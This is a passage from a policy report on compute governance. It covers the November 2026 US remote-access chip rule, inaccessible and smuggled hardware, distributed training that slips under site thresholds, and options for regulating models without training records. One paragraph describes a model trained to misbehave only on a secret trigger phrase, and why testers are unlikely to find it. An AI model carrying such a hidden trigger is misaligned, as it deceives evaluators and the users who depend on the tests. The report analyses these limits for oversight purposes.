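The regulator could limit the damage by collecting only monthly totals for large customers, deleting them after a fixed period, and keeping names separate from figures until a total crossed the threshold. Providers could also use cryptographic methods that add up encrypted figures and reveal only the totals above the threshold. They would still need a common way to identify customers, and encryption would not correct a false figure. International pooling would be harder, since a provider in country C might not be allowed to share customers' records with country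 D.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls have mainly restricted chip sales. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

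Buying advanced chips through a foreign branch was already restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters needed a licence to send them to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), this requirement survived the government's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. A separate chip rule from January 2026 also addressed remote use by requiring, among other things, that the chips' recipient check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

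The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center anywhere outside the United States that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so an exporter cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask.

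The limit is 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers because it processes them twice as fast. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s.

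That limits capacity rather than total compute. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A capacity limit is easier to audit because the auditor can count the chips available to a customer without knowing how long or how intensively the customer used them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. The rule would therefore cover an operator that split a customer's chips among its own connected sites. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. Each provider would supply about 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit, for a total of 33 million.

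The rule's other main provisions are these:

- **Customer checks.** Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.
- **Later changes.** If a data center starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence.
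- **Existing services.** A data center that was already providing this much computing power has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.
- **Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.
- **Five more countries.** The same rule introduced the licences, mentioned earlier, for chip exports to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly reports.

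The bureau will decide data-center license applications case by case and is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It has few direct powers over foreign data centers, so it relies on their operators' need for more American chips. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Exempting recommender systems makes audits harder because these systems also need training, so a bill for chip-hours is not enough to tell whether a customer trained a video recommender or a language model. The operator would have to rely on the customer's description, look for differences in the technical data, or inspect the software.

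### Export control compared with a safety audit

The November rule restricts who can use the chips, whereas a safety audit examines what a developer does with them. If country A is not on the restricted list, Merrow can rent any number of chips under the data-center provision, even if it skips every safety test. A Chinese company above the limit needs a licence even if its safety practices are excellent. A licence does not show that the model is safe or that anyone examined its training.

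The two rules also differ in where they apply. The export rule's data-center provision covers foreign sites whether or not an auditor can enter them, while a coverage rule applies only where auditors have access. The export rule could therefore affect training in country B even though country A's safety rules would not.

The two could still support each other. To comply with the export rule, operators have to find out who owns their customers, how much capacity each customer has and which data centers work together. An auditor enforcing a compute threshold needs the same information. An inspection clause in the bureau's licences, like the one suggested earlier, would allow inspections only at sites that need a licence, and the bureau would need permission to share its findings with a safety regulator.

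Foreign governments would have more reason to keep safety inspectors out if they believed the inspectors were also collecting evidence for US export enforcement. A safety auditor separate from export enforcement, with strict limits on sharing information, might gain access to more data centers, but some of the work would be done twice.

### Earlier proposals and the bills in Congress

The US government first proposed customer checks for cybersecurity reasons. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order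 a year later.

Those checks would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier, so that the government could notice domestic risks. They also criticised the 2023 order and the EU AI Act for lacking practical ways to gather evidence, such as random spot checks. The November 2026 rule does not extend record keeping to domestic customers, since it concerns foreign data centers and customers from particular countries.

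Congress has considered laws to control remote access. A 2023 House bill, the CLOUD AI Act, would have stopped American companies from giving Chinese ones remote use of restricted chips, but it did not pass. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend the government's export-control powers to remote access in general. It had passed the House but was not yet law when the Commerce Department issued its rule.

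Lawler's bill would still matter now that the rule exists, because an agency can withdraw or rewrite its own rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The rule also controls what customers do remotely in an indirect way, through licences to export or transfer chips. A provider might challenge that approach in court, especially when the chips have not moved and only the customer has changed. A law that covered remote access directly would be harder to challenge on those grounds.

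### Arguments over making providers check

Supporters argue that a chip does the same work whether the customer owns or rents it. Lawler told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud", as ABC News reported, and so get around controls on physical exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with shipments. The argument applies equally to safety rules, because if a rule covered only chips that developers owned, they could easily avoid it by renting.

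Some of the industry's objections concern uncertainty. Morrison Foerster, in a note advising companies on whether to comment, suggests raising the size of the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. Companies with several sites may have to separate the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest. The firm also considers the rule's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements open to dispute. Providers that signed long contracts in reliance on the 2009 and 2014 advice can reasonably object to those statements.

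Providers can also object that customers who dislike being investigated will move to companies that use Chinese chips or answer to a less strict government. Heim and colleagues, who support giving providers these roles, accept that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They think any scheme has to be multilateral to keep AI work from moving to countries with weaker oversight. How many customers would leave depends on whether they could find enough suitable chips elsewhere.

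Host countries also have their own interests. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). It was also consulting affected companies about the cost to their business.

The burden is easiest to justify for very large customers. A $50,000 investigation of Merrow would cost Corvane less than 0.4% of the $13 million rental, but the same check on a customer spending $100,000 would cost half the contract. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to the few customers building frontier systems. That would keep the total cost low, but it works only if those customers can be recognised when they divide their work among providers.

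## Handling models trained on hardware that cannot be inspected

Even if every commercial provider kept perfect records, some AI chips would remain outside the audit. Some are in countries that refuse inspectors, smugglers moved others across borders, and manufacturers sold many more before anyone kept a registry.

### How much computing power is out of reach

Researchers usually measure mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates these by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

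The largest data centers that American or European auditors cannot inspect are probably in China. One of the biggest that outsiders have identified is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is a private company, but foreign inspectors would still need the Chinese government's consent to enter. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the buildings' power capacity from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment, then used sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside. They put the operating part of the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. No public estimate covers secret military sites.

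Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of sales on the Chinese grey market. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower estimate of 452,000. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

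China also makes its own chips, which tracking Nvidia's sales would miss. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. A shortage of fast memory is the main constraint on production. About half the chips are designed for processing prompts, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 500,000 H100s better suited to training.

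A registry that starts with new sales would miss older chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted them. Together these have about as much computing power as 217,000 H100s. The A100 figure is the least certain, and some of the chips will have failed. The older chips are also becoming less important because new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

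No single developer is likely to control all the chips in any of these groups. Horinger had taken about 11% of Huawei's total stock of one leading chip by August 2026, so the table assumes that one developer could gather a tenth of a scattered group. The last row uses the 1,000-chip threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested for licensing data centers.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) | Uncertainty |
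|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, whole site | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Range of 1.1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ from the chip estimate; weaker software could halve the result |
| A tenth of the smuggled chips | 66,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Range of 0.9 to 5.0 × 10²⁶, and one buyer may control far less than a tenth |
| A tenth of Huawei's 2026 chips suited to training | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | High, because evidence of large training runs on these chips is mixed |
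| A tenth of the older Nvidia chips | 22,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | High, because many owners hold them and some no longer work |
| One site just below 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Low for one site, but several sites could work together |

The rows overlap, so an auditor cannot add them up. Evidence on whether Chinese chips can train large models is mixed. Tom's Hardware cites an earlier report that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

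The first four runs would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the first three would exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶. All the runs would be small by the standards of the leading companies. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Horinger is about as large as the world's biggest AI data center was in August 2024. Since then, the size of the biggest has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

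Legal exports could also add to the stock of chips that inspectors cannot reach. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule introduced in January could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, which would be more than the median estimate of the number smuggled there through 2025. However, the United States could attach inspection conditions to the export licences.

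### Training over distant machines

Slow links used to confine large training runs to a single site. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, the corrections take up 140 gigabytes. Sending that takes about three seconds over a 400-gigabit data-center link, but more than three hours over a 100-megabit internet connection. At the slower speed, the transfers for a run of 80,000 steps would take about 28 years.

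A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the traffic by having sites exchange data less often. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data for H steps. It then sends out the total change in its weights. The sites average their changes, update their copies and start again. If H is 20, the sites exchange data a twentieth as often. They can also compress what they send, by a factor of about 146 in one large run. Together these measures would reduce the average transfer time in the example to about four seconds per step. Newer versions also let the chips keep working during the transfer.

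The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the useful share as

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

- η_H is the share left after the loss from infrequent exchanges, which is usually 2% to 10%.
- η_comp is the share left after the loss from compression, about 1%.
- η_rep is the share left after averaging copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 90% down to 15%, and falls as the number of copies grows.

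If the model does not fit in one site's memory, several sites have to share a copy, which brings a further penalty.

The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman found produced Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with models of similar size trained in data centers, such as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but the comparisons did not control for differences in data and training methods. Two other internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, involved models of 10 billion and 40 billion parameters.

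A later run relied mostly on consumer graphics cards, which an inventory of data-center chips would not include. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributor machines trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, although machines left the run 607 times. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a comparable system of H100s in one place. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, much less than Covenant-72B.

Rahman simulated much larger runs on sites each no more powerful than 16 H100s, the lowest registration threshold anyone had proposed. The sites had ordinary 100-megabit connections, and the runs could take up to about two years. The last column of the table gives the compute that a well-planned run in one data center would need to produce an equally good model.

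| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the EU threshold, spreading the hardware across sites costs about three times as much as keeping it at one site, which might not deter a determined developer. At California's threshold, the developer would pay $3.8 billion for a model that a training run at one site could match with about a fifth of the compute.

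These figures are extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumed that the developer had enough fresh data and could keep the project secret for up to two years. He considers it a robust finding that such runs can cross the thresholds, but regards the exact costs above 10²⁶ FLOP as very uncertain.

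A rule that covers only large sites could miss a large training run spread across small ones. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by adding up all the chips under common control, wherever they are. The deployment condition is less vulnerable to this problem because unregistered sites could not supply the evidence it requires.

Rahman thinks chip registries with location checks would work well against companies, as would whistleblower programmes, because running hundreds of sites requires many chips and many people. Against states, he rates the registries as medium and the whistleblower programmes as low. He rates monitoring of internet traffic as very weak against both companies and states, because most traffic is encrypted and each site would need less than 40 megabits per second. He also suggests registering clusters by memory as well as speed. If any site with more memory than 16 H100s had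 to register, a secret training run at the EU threshold would cost about 50% more. A short-notice inspection of a single site can expose a network, but newer training methods can continue when a site disappears, so inspectors should visit several suspected sites at once.

Scher and Thiergart proposed another remedy for data centers that inspectors can reach. A group of perhaps 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but its outside connection would be just fast enough to answer users and too slow for training. Better distributed training methods have made that limit harder to set. Under the earlier worst-case estimate of inference traffic, 128 busy chips would send out about 400 megabits per second, ten times what each of Rahman's sites would need for training. Operators would have to encode their outgoing text much more compactly before such a limit could allow inference and still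 block training.

### Capability gained without a large new run

A developer can also start from a model that someone else trained. Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei-led team says it used Huawei chips to update every weight in DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models. The team did not have to repeat the pre-training, which for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model used more than 32 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning can take far less compute than pre-training. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 64 H100s could finish in about a day. Merrow's original run took about 17,000 times as much. A job that small would not turn up in a search for large runs and would fall far below the EU's one-third limit for modified models. An audit of fine-tuning on accessible hardware could establish what data the developer added, but not where the starting weights came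 from. If Merrow's audited model were fine-tuned on inaccessible hardware, the auditor would know the model's origin but not what had changed since.

Distillation leaves even less evidence of the original training. Suppose a company buys 100 billion tokens of answers from a foreign developer's model and trains a 40-billion-parameter student on them. The training takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about three months on eight H100s. Replaying the student's training would not show how the foreign developer trained the teacher, though purchase records might show where the answers came from. The auditor would have to test the student's abilities directly.

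Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to tell whether a developer had avoided a threshold through fine-tuning, distillation or distributed training.

### When a model arrives without a training record

Suppose Tarn, an invented developer in a country that admits no foreign inspectors, wants to sell a model in country D. The model has no training record, so country D's regulator has four options.

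Refusing the model is the simplest option. The regulator does not have to show that the model is dangerous, and other developers keep their incentive to train where auditors can inspect. But refusal also keeps out safe models, including any from honest developers who lost their records.

The regulator could instead limit how businesses use the model, for example by allowing it to sort customer emails but not to control a power station. It could also require a local company to run the weights in an inspected data center, where an auditor could check which version was running. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines this kind of control over inference and warns that many small, scattered deployments could together rival a large one while each stayed too small to detect.

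Generous limits would weaken a deployment condition. If limited approval let Merrow keep more than about 92% of its $300 million domestic profit, the $25 million it saves by training abroad would exceed the profit it lost.

A third option is to require stronger tests than an audited model would face. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. They can also measure how often it gives harmful answers to a set of questions. If the model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar questions is below 0.1%. A service that answers a million such questions a day could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers daily.

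Testing is much worse at proving that an ability or a hidden behaviour is absent. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase were four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take more than 300 years. Testers with access to the weights could fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, but they might still miss some. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even when testers know they have the right model and can examine it securely.

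Outside tests also cannot reconstruct how the model was trained. The weights show how many parameters it has, and a close match with a published model may reveal which model it was built from. But the weights do not record what data was used, where the chips were, how many runs failed or whether the developer kept a more capable version for itself. If country D's safety standard requires certain precautions during training, no test of Tarn's finished model can confirm that Tarn took them.

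The fourth option is to accept an audit by Tarn's own government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and argues that China and the United States would both benefit from sharing advances in testing. A foreign regulator could save time by using such results, but it would first have to find out what the tests covered and whether anyone had inspected the training as well as the model. It could ask for the original measurements and permission to send observers, much as the PCAOB insisted on choosing which audits it inspected in China.

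The regulator can combine these options according to the risk. It could refuse a model with no record if tests reveal a dangerous ability, and allow a weaker model for low-risk work under a licence that expires after a year. To avoid rewarding missing records, it should charge Tarn for the extra tests and make full approval depend on a proper audit of the next version.

### Weights that anyone can download

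Refusal has less effect when the developer has published the weights. The regulator can ban cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from building products on it, and it can keep the model out of government contracts. But it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and anyone outside the country can keep sharing the file.

How much a hosting ban would limit a model's use depends partly on the model's size. Even at one byte per weight, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 20 H100s, which would cost about $600,000 at the price Baker and colleagues used. Most people would have to rent computing power to run it, so a hosting ban would stop much of the casual use. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming computer, so a ban would hardly affect its private users.

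A list of banned fingerprints would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The ban would have to include modified versions, and hosts would need to compare a model's weights with those of banned models. A criminal with a private copy would ignore the ban. The ban would mainly help by stopping hospitals, banks and other businesses from relying on a model whose training nobody had checked.

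Open weights make testing easier because the regulator needs no permission from the developer, can let several teams examine the same file, and knows that the developer cannot quietly change it later. But the regulator learns no more about where the model was trained than it would from private weights.

### The dispute over partial coverage

Supporters of a rule limited to accessible hardware can point to how concentrated AI computing is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, largely from some of these companies, so access to a few operators' hardware would cover much of the frontier.

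*America First*, an essay on slowing AI development, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and considers whether it could therefore slow progress alone. Critics of safety requirements worry that they would help China catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect is too small to matter and that it is unclear which side it would favour.

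Opponents argue more convincingly that a rule covering only accessible hardware makes developers that accept inspection pay for audits, while exempting those that hide, which are likely to be less careful. The rule may also persuade some developers to move abroad.

A rule that covers only developers using accessible hardware reduces total risk by less if the developers it misses are riskier. Suppose ten developers pose equal risks, and the rule halves the risk from the seven it covers. Total risk falls by 35%. If each of the other three is instead four times as risky as a covered developer, total risk falls by only 18%. If two covered developers then switch to hardware that cannot be inspected, the reduction is 13%. The rule still helps, but lawmakers might get more safety for the same money by tracking chips or paying whistleblowers.

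The value of partial coverage also depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the world's most capable model or from any model above a certain level of capability. In the first case, auditing the largest data centers addresses most of the problem for now. In the second, it only delays the problem. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a site like Horinger could match a model from today's Colossus 2 in about two and a half years without adding chips.
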